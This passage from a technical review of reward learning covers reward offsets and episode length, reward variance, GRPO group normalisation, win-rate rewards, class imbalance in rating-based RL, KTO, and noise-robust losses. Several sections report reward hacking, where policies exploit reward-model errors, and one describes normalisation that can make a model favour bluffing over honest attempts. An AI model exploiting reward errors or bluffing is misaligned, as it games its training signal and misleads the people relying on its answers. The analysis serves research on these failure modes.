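If all episodes have the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step adds the same amount to every return, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The constant matters when the agent's behaviour affects how long an episode lasts.

Suppose the agent can open the drawer in 10 steps, which ends the episode, or do nothing until the 50-step limit. The learned reward is 1 for the step that opens the drawer and −0.1 for every other step. Opening the drawer has a return of 9 × (−0.1) + 1 = 0.1, and doing nothing has a return of −5. If the experimenter adds 0.2 to every step's reward, the returns become 2.1 and 5, so doing nothing becomes the best policy. Any constant above about 0.13 has this effect. Conversely, in a task where the episode ends when a robot falls over, negative rewards for ordinary steps can make falling at once the best policy.

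When all segments are equally long, neither comparisons nor the RbRL loss can reveal the error. Setting the mean reward to zero, as Christiano and colleagues did, only replaces one arbitrary constant with another. It is safer to run every episode for the same number of steps and keep scoring the agent with the reward model after the drawer is open.

### An accurate reward that teaches slowly

A reward model can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still be a poor basis for training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied reward variance, which measures how much rewards differ among the outputs that the current policy is likely to produce. Training by policy gradient shifts probability towards outputs with above-average rewards. If all the likely outputs have nearly the same reward, training shifts little probability, even if the reward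 model ranks them correctly.

They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount has a lower limit proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this limit is 10 times higher. Multiplying all rewards by c multiplies the variance by c², so an experimenter can always increase the variance by scaling up the rewards, but by the algebra above this also weakens the KL penalty. To compare their reward models fairly, Razin and colleagues first put them all on a common scale.

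In their main experiment, they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on preferences based on its scores, and made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on each reward.

| Reward | Pairs of the policy's own outputs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
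| Learned, all preferences on the policy's own outputs | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| Learned, no preferences on the policy's own outputs | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| True reward | 100% | 0.256 |
| True reward, squeezed | 100% | 0.111 |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward worked better than training on the true reward. Across the rewards in this experiment, the increase in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. These correlations come from only a few reward functions, one of which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate and flat, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general.

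Accuracy matters more as training goes on. In long runs with the learned rewards, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, because the policy had started to exploit errors in the reward model (reward hacking). In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed between language models, since a reward model that separates one policy's outputs well may give nearly equal scores to another's.

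### What each control discards

Experimenters have several ways to keep rewards on a workable scale. The table applies four of them to two sets of five returns, one evenly spaced and one with an extreme value. The last row uses the function tanh(x/4), which lies between −1 and 1.

| Control | Returns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Returns 0, 1, 2, 3, 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max rescaling | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0, 0.025, 0.05, 0.075, 1 |
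| Mean 0, variance 1 | −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71, 1.41 | −0.60, −0.53, −0.47, −0.40, 2.00 |
| Ranks, from 0 to 1 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 |
| Bounded output | 0, 0.24, 0.46, 0.64, 0.76 | 0, 0.24, 0.46, 0.64, 1.00 |

Min-max rescaling and standardising both discard the zero point and the unit. Under both methods, one extreme return squeezes the other four together, and a segment's value changes when the rest of the batch changes. Ranking removes the effect of an extreme value's size, but it also discards the gaps between returns, so a return of 40 counts no more than a return of 4 in the same position. A bounded output is the only one of the four that doesn't depend on the other segments, and it keeps the zero point, but it makes returns at the ends of the range, such as 40 and 80, indistinguishable.

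Standardising also causes problems when rewards are rare. Most batches then contain only small errors in the predicted returns, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns these errors into large signals. DreamerV3 therefore divides by the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of returns, smoothed over time, and only when that range is above 1. If the range is 0.02, the returns stay unchanged instead of being multiplied by 50. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) applies this rule, with the same threshold, to PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. The threshold makes sense only if the returns have a meaningful unit. If a learned reward has an arbitrary unit, a range of 0.02 may be noise or the whole difference between a closed drawer and an open one.

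Luu and colleagues relabel the buffer after each reward model update, which keeps old and new rewards consistent, but the scale can still jump from one version of the model to the next. If the new rewards are twice as large, the agent's estimates of future return, learned from the old rewards, are half what they should be until the agent updates them. Giving each version's output the same mean and spread before relabelling reduces these jumps, but it also hides any real rise in the average quality of the buffer.

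### Normalising within a group

Much current training of language and image models standardises rewards within small groups. The method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, a judge or reward model scores each one, and the program computes

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

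Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had earlier standardised rewards separately for each prompt in image models, but it used a running mean and standard deviation over past images, so a whole batch could get positive advantages if it was better than earlier ones. GRPO compares answers only with others in the same group.

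If four answers score 7.0, 7.1, 7.0 and 7.2, the mean is 7.075 and the standard deviation is 0.083, so the advantages are about −0.9, 0.3, −0.9 and 1.5. Scores of 1, 4, 1 and 7 would give the same advantages, and so would 2.0, 2.1, 2.0 and 2.2. Unless all the scores in a group are identical, the squares of its advantages add up to the number of answers, so the group has the same total weight in training however little its answers differ. A group of identical scores has no effect.

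Ratings therefore lose most of what distinguishes them from comparisons. The program removes their level when it subtracts the mean, and the size of their differences when it divides by the standard deviation. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that with two answers per prompt, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the scores. The better answer gets an advantage of 1 and the other −1, just as if the judge had compared them.

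When each reward depends only on its own answer, subtracting the mean reduces noise without changing the training objective, apart from a constant that the learning rate absorbs (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026). Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective, and the Dr. GRPO variant omits this step.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) analyses a case where this matters. A model can make an honest attempt, which earns r if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, or bluff and earn b. Suppose r = 1.1, b = 1, the chance of success is 50%, and each group contains one attempt and one bluff. The attempt earns 0.1 more than the bluff half the time and 1 less the other half, so on average training should favour bluffing. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences the same size, so the two cases cancel. If the program only subtracts the mean and the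 model bluffs equally often on every question, training favours honest attempts once r/b exceeds 1 divided by the average chance of success, which is 2 here. With the division, the threshold also depends on the group size, how often the model bluffs and how much the questions differ in difficulty.

How much harm dividing by a group's standard deviation does depends on the kind of score. If a group contains eight answers and each is simply right or wrong, the standard deviation can't be very small unless it is zero. The division multiplies the differences by 2 when half the answers are right and by about 3 when only one is. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that the standard deviation of averaged judgements can be very small without being zero. Its models recommend lists of items to users, and the reward for an item is the share of responders who named it. If one list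 in a group contains an item that one of 40 people named, and the other lists contain nothing that anyone named, that list gets the same advantage as if all 40 had named the item. One training run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps. A run with another model and a control on length trained normally, so the divergence is a worst case. Scaling by the standard deviation of a whole batch avoided it. Averages of several raters' marks can cause the same problem.

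*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found little effect in practice. After 80 training steps on school mathematics problems, a 1-billion-parameter model reached 52.6% accuracy with the standard method. With Dr. GRPO, which also drops a normalisation for length, it reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, so the gains were about the size of the difference between the runs. Answers in this test were either right or wrong, so the result is weak evidence about finely graded scores from a judge.

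### Win rates in place of scores

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call the amplified differences an illusory advantage and blame them for reward hacking in image generation. When they trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on scores from the reward model HPSv2, the scores kept rising, but the images became badly oversaturated after about 160 steps. With another reward model, UnifiedReward, the images gradually turned unnaturally dark. HPSv2's scores were closer together within each group than UnifiedReward's, which fits the explanation.

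Their remedy is to compare every pair of images in a group and use each image's win rate as its reward:

win rate of i = (number of images that i beats) / (G − 1),

where G is the number of images in the group. To separate the effect of win rates from that of the judge, they also converted UnifiedReward's ordinary scores into win rates. UniGenBench, their own benchmark, and GenEval both test whether an image matches its prompt. The aesthetic score comes from a model that played no part in training.

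| Reward used for training | UniGenBench | GenEval | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 6.31 |
| The same scores as win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from direct comparisons | 69.46 | 70.53 | 6.52 |

The full method scored best on every measure, with the largest gains in rendering text and on prompts that need logical reasoning. Computing the rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3 for groups of eight, and it took 22 seconds instead of 5 for groups of sixteen.

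Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that changing from scores to relative preferences is the main stabilising factor. Converting the scores to preferences reduced the drift towards dark images, but it accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.8 points gained on UniGenBench. The rest came with the change to direct comparisons, for which they used a different model that reasons before it answers, so the benchmark gain is mostly evidence for a better judge.

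The arithmetic also suggests that win rates remove less of the amplification than the argument implies, because the method still divides them by their standard deviation. The scores 7.0, 7.1, 7.0 and 7.2 become win rates of 0, 2/3, 0 and 1, and then advantages of about −1.0, 0.6, −1.0 and 1.3, close to the original ones. Win rates do limit the influence of a single unusual score. In a group of eight, an image that differs from seven equal ones can have an advantage of up to 2.6, but if the judge ranks all eight consistently, the best one has an advantage of 1.5, whether the images are very different or almost the same.

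*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to agents that plan trips and write research reports. As the agent improves, its answers become more alike, and a judge that scores them one at a time may put them all between 0.8 and 0.9. Zhang, Chen and colleagues scored the same trajectories repeatedly and found that the noise was about as large as the differences within a group. If the true scores and the noise both have a standard deviation of 0.05, half of the variance that GRPO standardises is noise. If the standard deviation of the true scores is 0.5 and the noise stays the same, noise makes up 1% of the variance.

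*ArenaRL* ranks trajectories in a knockout tournament, seeded by comparing each with a reference trajectory, and spaces the rewards evenly from 0 to 1 by rank. For eight trajectories this takes 14 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair, and the average win rate on travel planning is almost the same (32.5% against 32.9%). In the main test, agents trained this way beat a baseline in 41.8% of travel tasks, compared with 16.4% for GRPO with ordinary scores. On research reports the figures were 64.3% and 25.2%, counting only tasks with a valid answer. This comparison changed more than the reward format, because the pairwise judge also read the agent's reasoning and use of tools, while the judge for GRPO saw only the final answer.

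Gao and colleagues note that the win rates within a group always add up to the same total. With eight images there are 28 comparisons, so the average win rate is one half both before and after training, however much the images improve. Training can still improve the model by favouring images that beat the rest, but the average reward can't show whether it has, so tracking improvement requires a separate, absolute measure. They also prove that, in general, updates from such rewards are not the gradient of any single objective, so with circular preferences the training may not settle on one answer.

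### Keeping some of the absolute information

Other recent methods keep the scores but try to give unreliable ones less weight. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) scores each answer twice and treats disagreement between the two scores as a sign of unreliability. Unreliable answers have less influence on the group's mean and spread, and if the whole group is unreliable, the method shrinks all of the group's advantages. Relative weights within the group can't do this, because they don't change when every answer becomes equally doubtful. However, scoring twice can only reveal inconsistency, so a judge that always prefers dark images would still look reliable.

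Bai and colleagues address the problem earlier, while the reward model is learning to score. They trained a model to score images separately, then refined it on pairs of images ranked by their rewards. They found that a Bradley–Terry-style reward pushed the scores to the ends of the scale, because a wider gap always increased the reward, even when the better image was already ahead. They replaced it with a rule that rewards a score only if it is on the correct side of the other image's average score by a set margin, with no extra reward for a wider gap.

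They then used the scores to train an image-editing model and compared the result with training on EditScore, a reward model eight times as large. By step 300, the standard deviation of rewards within a group had fallen by 14.9% with their model and by 50.5% with EditScore. The findings of Razin and colleagues suggest that the smaller model's reward should be more useful late in training. But the edited images were almost equally good, with scores of 4.52 and 4.51 on one benchmark. GRPO may partly explain this, because it divides by the standard deviation, which restores the size of the advantages even after the spread has halved.

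## What happens when most trajectories get the same rating?

When most trajectories get the same rating, the learned reward tends to vary little, and an agent learns slowly from such a reward. This problem is known as class imbalance, where some rating classes have far more examples than others. An untrained agent fails at nearly everything, so nearly all its early ratings are bad, but the ratings can skew toward good once it mostly succeeds. White and colleagues warn that, for this reason, long training may not help reward learning.

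The stored ratings also lag behind the agent's performance. Suppose a teacher rates 50 segments per session. The agent fails in every segment for the first 100 sessions, then succeeds in 80% of segments. After ten more sessions, only 400 of the 5,500 stored ratings are good, or about 7%.

In some tasks the skew lasts throughout training. Luu and colleagues found that the share of Good ratings rose during training on three robot-arm tasks but stayed almost constant on their simulated kitchen tasks, where success comes only at the end of a trajectory. In one successful attempt to pick a tomato out of a sink, the VLM rated nine of the eleven steps Bad, one Average and only the last Good.

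Raters also skew the data. Participants who rated robot clips for Kharyal and colleagues used between six and seven classes on average. If 100 ratings had been spread evenly, each class would have held about 15 clips, but some held only one.

### Why comparisons suffer less

If a program shows two segments in random order, the rater is equally likely to prefer the first or the second, however bad the agent is. The labels therefore stay balanced, as Luu and colleagues point out. The Bradley–Terry loss also has no class boundaries that depend on the rest of the batch.

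With pairwise preferences, though, the imbalance is in the pairs instead of the answers. If 2% of segments are successes, about 96% of random pairs contain two failures and only about 4% contain exactly one success, so about two of every 50 comparisons show the difference between success and failure. If the teacher may answer "no difference" and the program discards those answers, most of the 50 comparisons may produce no training data. If the teacher has to choose, most of the answers rank one failure above another, whether or not they really differ.

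### What a one-class batch does to RbRL

Suppose that there are three classes and every segment in a training batch is rated bad. Because RbRL gives unused marks no width, "bad" then takes up the whole range from 0 to 1, and "ok" and "good" shrink to the single point 1. For a segment with rescaled return x, the probability of the mark "bad" simplifies to

Q(bad) = 1 / [1 + 2 exp(−k(1 − x))].

With k = 1, this is 58% for a return of 0 and 33% for a return of 1. The loss falls as returns move towards 0, but it does not depend on which segment has which return. For example, swapping the returns of a segment with a nearly open drawer and one with a closed drawer does not change the loss.

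Ten identical ratings give no information about order, so they should ideally leave the reward model unchanged, but RbRL still changes it. If the program treats the smallest and largest returns in the batch as constants, training lowers every predicted return, and the highest ones most. If gradients also pass through the rescaling, training moves most of the returns closer together and raises the current highest one further above them, regardless of which segment it belongs to. Luu and colleagues report that the reward model ends up predicting the dominant class almost everywhere. The agent then gets nearly the same reward whatever it does.

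How often this happens depends on the batch size. A batch of b random segments misses a class with share p with probability

(1 − p)ᵇ.

If a class makes up 2% of a large dataset, a batch of 32 segments contains no examples of it 52% of the time (0.98³² ≈ 0.52). If all the other segments are bad, those batches contain only one class.

Luu and colleagues used batches of 512. Only about three in 100,000 batches of that size would contain no examples of a class that makes up 2% of the data. One-class batches become common only when the dominant class is close to 100% of the data; at 99.9%, they make up 60% of batches. Such an extreme imbalance is plausible early in training, but these figures suggest that one-class batches explain less of the trouble once successes are no longer very rare. The more likely cause then is that the dominant class supplies nearly all of the loss.

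White and colleagues set their boundaries using all the rated segments, so the boundaries collapse only while the whole dataset has a single class. However, the program has to compute the return of every rated segment whenever it updates the boundaries.

### Balanced batches and class weights

Luu and colleagues use stratified sampling, which means that the program draws each batch so that every rating class is present. In the simplest version, each of the n classes supplies an equal share of the batch. If class i has Nᵢ rated segments, each draw picks a particular one of them with probability

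1 / (n × Nᵢ).

If 1,000 ratings include 900 bad, 80 ok and 20 good, a balanced batch of 512 contains each good segment about 8.5 times and fewer than a fifth of the bad ones. RbRL then has a boundary to learn from in every batch, but the good segments repeat so often that the reward model may learn to recognise those 20 images instead of what an open drawer looks like.

Balancing batches also can't add a class that is missing from the dataset. If 2% of the agent's segments are good, there is a 36% chance that a first session of 50 ratings includes no good segments.

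Class weights leave the sampling alone and multiply each segment's loss by a number that depends on its class. Full inverse-frequency weights are

wᵢ = N / (n × Nᵢ),

where N is the total number of ratings. In the example, the weights are 0.37 for bad, 4.17 for ok and 16.7 for good, so each class has the same total weight. However, the gradient becomes noisier, because a small batch often has no good segment and then occasionally has one that counts 45 times as much as a bad one. A standard measure of this cost is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². Here it is about 141, so for some purposes the 1,000 weighted ratings are worth no more than 141 equally weighted ones.

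Weights also don't help in RbRL when every segment in a batch has the same rating. If every segment is rated bad, the weights multiply the whole loss by 0.37, but the boundaries stay at 1.

### Correcting twice for the same skew

Luu and colleagues use both remedies. They describe their weights only as "based on class frequency" and give no formula. They mention inverse-frequency weights for a different part of their real-robot experiments, learning when to open and close the gripper, but the rating loss may not use the same rule.

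Balanced batches and full inverse-frequency weights each remove the whole skew, so using both creates a new skew in the opposite direction. The table shows how the total loss weight is divided in the example with 900, 80 and 20 ratings.

| Method | Bad | Ok | Good | Weight of one good segment relative to one bad | Share of total weight for one good segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random batches, no weights | 90% | 8% | 2% | 1 | 0.1% |
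| Balanced batches | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 45 | 1.7% |
| Random batches, full weights | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 45 | 1.7% |
| Balanced batches, full weights | 1.7% | 19.7% | 78.6% | 2,025 | 3.9% |

With both corrections, the 20 good segments have more than three quarters of the total weight. To avoid this, a program can compute the weights from the batch it has actually drawn:

weight for class i = intended share of class i / share of class i in the batch.

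If the batch is balanced and the intended shares are equal, every weight is 1. The same formula can restore the original shares. In a balanced batch, weights of 2.7, 0.24 and 0.06 return the loss to its 90/8/2 split, and the batch still contains every class when the program sets the boundaries. Luu and colleagues' ablation removes the sampling and the weights together, so it cannot show whether both are needed or whether they overcorrect.

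### Moved boundaries and repeated mistakes

Balancing also changes which returns count as bad in RbRL. Suppose the reward model is untrained, so the returns in every class are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The class boundaries then lie at about 0.90 and 0.98 in a random batch with shares of 90%, 8% and 2%, but at about 0.33 and 0.67 in a balanced batch.

When k is 30, a segment that the teacher rated bad and that has a return of 0.5 is well inside the bad interval in the random batch, so its loss is almost zero. In the balanced batch, the same segment is in the middle of the ok interval, so its predicted probability of being bad is 3% and its loss is 3.4. Only the balanced batch pushes the return down. This helps early in training, when the random batch would leave most failures at the returns the untrained network gave them.

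But balancing the batches also removes information that RbRL was designed to use. White and colleagues set the boundaries to match the class sizes because people may use the ratings in very different proportions. In random batches, this untrained model's first boundary would be at 0.9 for a strict teacher who rates 900 segments bad and at 0.5 for a lenient one who rates 500 bad. In balanced batches it is at 0.33 for both, so the teachers' standards affect the reward only through which segments are in which class. Taking the boundaries from the full dataset and using balanced batches only for the loss would keep the class sizes, but bring back the wide "bad" interval that gives misplaced failures almost no loss.

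Balancing also gives mistakes in rare classes more weight. In the table, one failure wrongly marked good has 0.1% of the total weight without any correction, 1.7% with one correction and 3.9% with two. Such mistakes also arise easily. If 20 of 1,000 segments are real successes and the teacher wrongly marks only 2% of the other 980 as good, about half of the "good" labels are wrong. After balancing over three classes, those roughly 20 errors have about a sixth of the total weight.

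The same weakness is clearer in R4, which draws one trajectory from each class 64 times per update. A class with a single member contributes the same trajectory every time, so if a participant misrated that trajectory by accident, every draw includes the error. R4 also needs at least two classes to learn anything, since a single trajectory always has rank 0. If a middle class is empty, the program has to renumber the ratings. Otherwise, with only bad and good trajectories, the ranks would be 0 and 1 but the ratings would be 0 and 2, so even a perfect reward model would have a loss of 0.5.

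### Choosing which segments to rate

Another approach is to collect less skewed ratings. In their simulated experiments, White and colleagues trained several reward models on the same ratings and requested a rating for the segment where the models' predictions had the largest standard deviation. This avoids repeatedly rating the same failure, but the models may also disagree about an unusual failure that has no bearing on the task.

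Kharyal and colleagues instead select trajectories by predicted return. Their program keeps the 50 most recent trajectories, sorts them, and takes a third of its sample from the top 30% and the rest from the other 70%. From each chosen trajectory, it cuts either a random segment or the segment with the highest predicted return, with equal probability.

The split between top and bottom has little effect by itself, because taking a third of the sample from the top 30% gives only 11% more from that group than random sampling would. The cutting rule probably matters more, because half of the time it selects the most promising moment of a trajectory that mostly fails. But the rule depends on the current reward model, so the program is no more likely to show the teacher a partial success that the model does not yet detect.

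In the ablation, Kharyal and colleagues removed this sampling rule and a schedule that collects more ratings early in training. On two of three simulated tasks, R4 did about as well without either. Using one was enough to maintain performance, and using both gave small but consistent gains.

None of these rules can provide successes that the agent has never had. To shorten exploration in their kitchen tasks, Luu and colleagues put three human demonstrations of each task into the replay buffer before training. This also gave the VLM successful behaviour to rate from the start. It rated about 1,000 segments, two thirds of the total budget, before the agent began learning online. This approach works only if someone can demonstrate the task, and learning from ratings is supposed to make demonstrations unnecessary.

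Any rule for selecting segments to be rated also changes what the class sizes mean. If the program selects promising segments, the share of good ratings no longer measures how often the agent succeeds, and RbRL sets its class boundaries from the selected sample.

### Splitting and merging classes

If 90% of segments are rated "bad", the teacher can divide that class into finer ones, which helps only if the teacher can tell them apart. Splitting "bad" into three equal classes would raise the entropy of the 90/8/2 ratings from 0.54 to 1.97 bits, and the reward model could then learn, for example, that a barely open drawer is better than a closed one.

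Kharyal and colleagues build this into R4. On a simulated walking task, their program began with 16 classes, eight of them for returns below 100 on a scale that goes up to 1,000. After the first 40 ratings it merged those eight classes into three, leaving ten in total. This gives fine distinctions while the agent performs poorly and removes them once it improves and they matter less. Kharyal and colleagues compare this to how people adjust their standards over time.

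Merging rating classes requires no new ratings from the teacher. In the walking task, every boundary in the later scale is also a boundary in the earlier one, so the program can convert the old ratings automatically. Splitting a class later requires the teacher to look at its segments again, because a stored "bad" does not record which kind of bad it was. Starting with a fine scale and merging is therefore safer.

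The evidence for this remedy is thin so far. The ratings came from a program that knew the true returns and could apply 16 classes without error, which a person or a VLM could not do. The ablation also kept the changing classes, so their contribution is unknown. Kharyal and colleagues argue that changing the classes would be harder in RbRL, whose performance depends more on the number of classes.

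### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Developers of language models have a similar problem when users mark answers with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, because the two need not be equally common. Many preference methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), need pairs of answers to the same prompt. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each answer. The method is named after the psychologists whose model of how people value gains and losses inspired it.

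KTO trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model. Let r be the logarithm of how much more probable an answer is under the current model than under the reference model, and let z₀ be a reference point, the KL divergence between the two models. In the form that *Humanline* (2025) gives, the loss for one answer is

λ_D × [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))] if it is desirable, and
λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))] if it is undesirable,

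where σ is the logistic function and β controls how quickly the loss levels off. Training raises r for desirable answers and lowers it for undesirable ones. λ_D and λ_U are the weights of the two classes. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) makes the connection explicit by applying KTO to a two-class classifier. The result resembles ordinary cross-entropy with class weights, except that it gives less weight to examples about which the classifier is already confident.

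With n_D desirable and n_U undesirable answers, the weights balance the classes when

λ_D × n_D = λ_U × n_U.

Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable answers from a balanced dataset, then weighted the remaining ones by λ_D = 13.33 and the undesirable ones by λ_U = 1. A λ_D of 10 would have balanced the two groups exactly, so the desirable answers had a third more total weight than the undesirable ones. They report that KTO can match DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples.

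Later studies found that weights cannot fully make up for missing desirable examples. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) set the weights by the balance formula and removed examples from one class at a time. More data helped in either class, but removing desirable examples hurt performance much more than removing undesirable ones.

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, went further and discarded 99% of either the desirable or the undesirable answers. They trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model and had another language model compare its answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. With only 1% of the undesirable answers left, the model trained with KTO won 48.3% of these comparisons. With only 1% of the desirable answers left, it won 22.6% and produced many repeated and meaningless words.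 Their own method, PRO-B, at first won only 5.6%.

Guo and colleagues suspected that the models were moving too far from the reference model for so little data. Raising β, even a hundredfold, had not solved the problem. PRO-B has a separate setting for how strongly training holds the model near the reference, and raising it from 2.5 to 17.5 increased the win rate to 57.2%, above the 53.4% PRO-B reached with the full dataset. This gain came from limiting how far the model moved, not from giving the rare class more weight. The comparison with KTO is uneven because PRO-B had an extra setting to tune.

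Early in training, an agent has many examples of what to avoid and very few of what to do, like the language model with 1% desirable answers. That model's meaningless text probably has no direct counterpart in RbRL or R4, because they fit a reward model first and then let the agent look for better behaviour by trial and error. But a reward model fitted to a few successes can also be wrong about everything unlike them. A larger class weight makes it fit those successes more closely but adds no new examples.

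## How can a reward be learned from ratings that are often wrong?

Balancing the rating classes gives more weight to mistakes in the rare ones, so a method for learning from ratings also has to cope with wrong labels, which can be common. Luu and colleagues had Gemini rate images from one expert trajectory per task ten times and compared the Bad and Good ratings with the simulator's record of failure and success. The ratings matched the simulator 90% of the time for sweeping a cube into a hole, 67% for pushing a ball into a goal and 65% for opening a drawer. Some of the mismatch on the drawer may arise because the simulator counts it as open only beyond a set distance, which the prompt did not mention.

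### Random, adjacent and systematic errors

A random error replaces the right rating with any other rating, regardless of what the segment shows. People make such errors when they slip or get tired, and White and colleagues warn that raters may become less consistent as their attention fades. VLMs make them too. Luu and colleagues found that Gemini could rate the same segment differently across queries, even at a sampling temperature of zero.

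Raters confuse adjacent classes when a segment is close to the boundary between them, such as one that shows a nearly open drawer. These errors usually do less harm because the rating is only one class off.

A systematic error favours or penalises some feature every time it appears. When Luu and colleagues asked Gemini to rate the drawer in four classes, it occasionally rated a successfully opened drawer Bad or even Very Bad, and they suspect that the VLM is biased.

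Random errors tend to cancel over many ratings, unlike systematic ones. Accuracy varied by only about four percentage points across the ten trials, which Luu and colleagues take as a sign that the inconsistencies are minor. But each figure is an average over a whole trajectory, so it would be fairly stable whether the errors were random or the VLM made the same mistakes every time. The low variation therefore does not show which kind of error is more common.

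### Cross-entropy and mean absolute error

Luu and colleagues handle noise by replacing cross-entropy with the mean absolute error (MAE). For one segment, this is the sum over all classes of the gap between the label (1 for the teacher's mark, 0 for the others) and the predicted probability. If the model gives the teacher's mark a probability of p, that class contributes 1 − p. The other classes have a total probability of 1 − p, so they contribute the same again:

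MAE = 2(1 − p), compared with −log p for cross-entropy.

Suppose a teacher marks a segment good, but the model gives that label a probability p of 0.05. The MAE is 1.9 and the cross-entropy is 3.0, but their slopes differ much more. As p increases, MAE falls at a rate of 2 and cross-entropy at a rate of 1/p, which is 20. If p were 0.95, the rates would be 2 and 1.05. Cross-entropy therefore gives the surprising label 19 times as much weight as the expected one, while MAE weights them equally.

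This extra weight is useful if the surprising label is right. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) point out in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* that the extra weight makes a network concentrate on difficult examples but also overfit to wrong labels.

The two losses also lead to different predictions. Suppose the dataset has 100 nearly identical images of a closed drawer, of which the teacher marked 70 bad and 30 good. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model predicts "bad" with a probability of 0.7, the fraction of images marked bad. The total MAE is 70 × 2(1 − p) + 30 × 2p = 140 − 80p, where p is now the predicted probability of "bad". This is lowest at p = 1, where the model predicts the majority label with certainty.

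Cross-entropy would still favour "bad" here, so noise does the most damage when a network can tell the 30 images apart and memorise their wrong marks. Networks can easily do this. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2017 study in which deep networks fitted entirely random labels.

### Why uniform noise cancels

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that MAE tolerates uniform noise. The proof depends on what happens when the loss is added up over every label the teacher could have given. With n classes whose probabilities p₁ to pₙ add up to 1,

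Σᵢ 2(1 − pᵢ) = 2n − 2,

whatever the model predicts. The same sum for cross-entropy depends on the predictions and has no upper limit. A loss with a constant sum is called symmetric.

Now suppose the teacher gives the wrong mark with probability η, and each of the n − 1 wrong marks is equally likely. Let L be the loss for the right mark. The losses for all the wrong marks then add up to 2n − 2 − L, so the expected loss is

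(1 − η)L + [η/(n − 1)] × (2n − 2 − L) = 2η + [1 − ηn/(n − 1)] × L.

The noise adds a constant and multiplies the original loss by a factor that does not depend on the model. As long as this factor is positive, the model with the lowest loss on clean labels also has the lowest expected loss on noisy ones. This requires

η < (n − 1)/n,

or an error rate below 50% for two classes, 67% for three and 80% for five. At the limit, every mark is equally likely whatever the segment shows, so the labels carry no information.

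The best model stays the same, but finding it takes more data because the useful part of the loss shrinks. With three classes, that part is multiplied by 0.55 when 30% of labels are wrong and by 0.1 when 60% are wrong. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry's upper limit on the extra errors from using a finite dataset is inversely proportional to this factor, so it is ten times as high at 60% noise as with clean labels.

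They tested the losses by corrupting the training labels of standard datasets and measuring accuracy on test data with correct labels. The table shows averages over six runs for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and news stories (RCV1). In the last column, the noise depends on the true class, but the right label is still the most common one.

| Dataset and loss | Clean labels | 30% uniform noise | 60% uniform noise | Noise that depends on class |
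|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, cross-entropy | 99.4% | 91.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |
| MNIST, MAE | 99.2% | 98.9% | 98.0% | 97.1% |
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 78.1% | 56.0% | 30.8% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10, MAE | 78.1% | 70.1% | 53.3% | 61.4% |
| RCV1, cross-entropy | 91.3% | 87.4% | 79.1% | 74.2% |
| RCV1, MAE | 87.3% | 86.9% | 86.4% | 85.9% |

MAE did better than cross-entropy in every noisy case except the news stories at 30% noise, where cross-entropy was slightly ahead. But MAE still lost 25 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 60% noise, even though the theorem's limit for ten classes is 90% noise. It was also clearly worse than cross-entropy on the clean news stories.

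### Where the guarantee stops

A VLM's errors are not uniform. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry give a second guarantee, which covers noise that depends on the true class. It requires the correct rating to be more likely than each wrong one, and the best model to have zero loss on clean labels. The form of RbRL that Luu and colleagues use cannot meet the second condition, because its predictions stay close to uniform, as with k = 1. With three classes, it never gives a rating a probability above 58%, so the MAE of a segment never falls below about 0.85.

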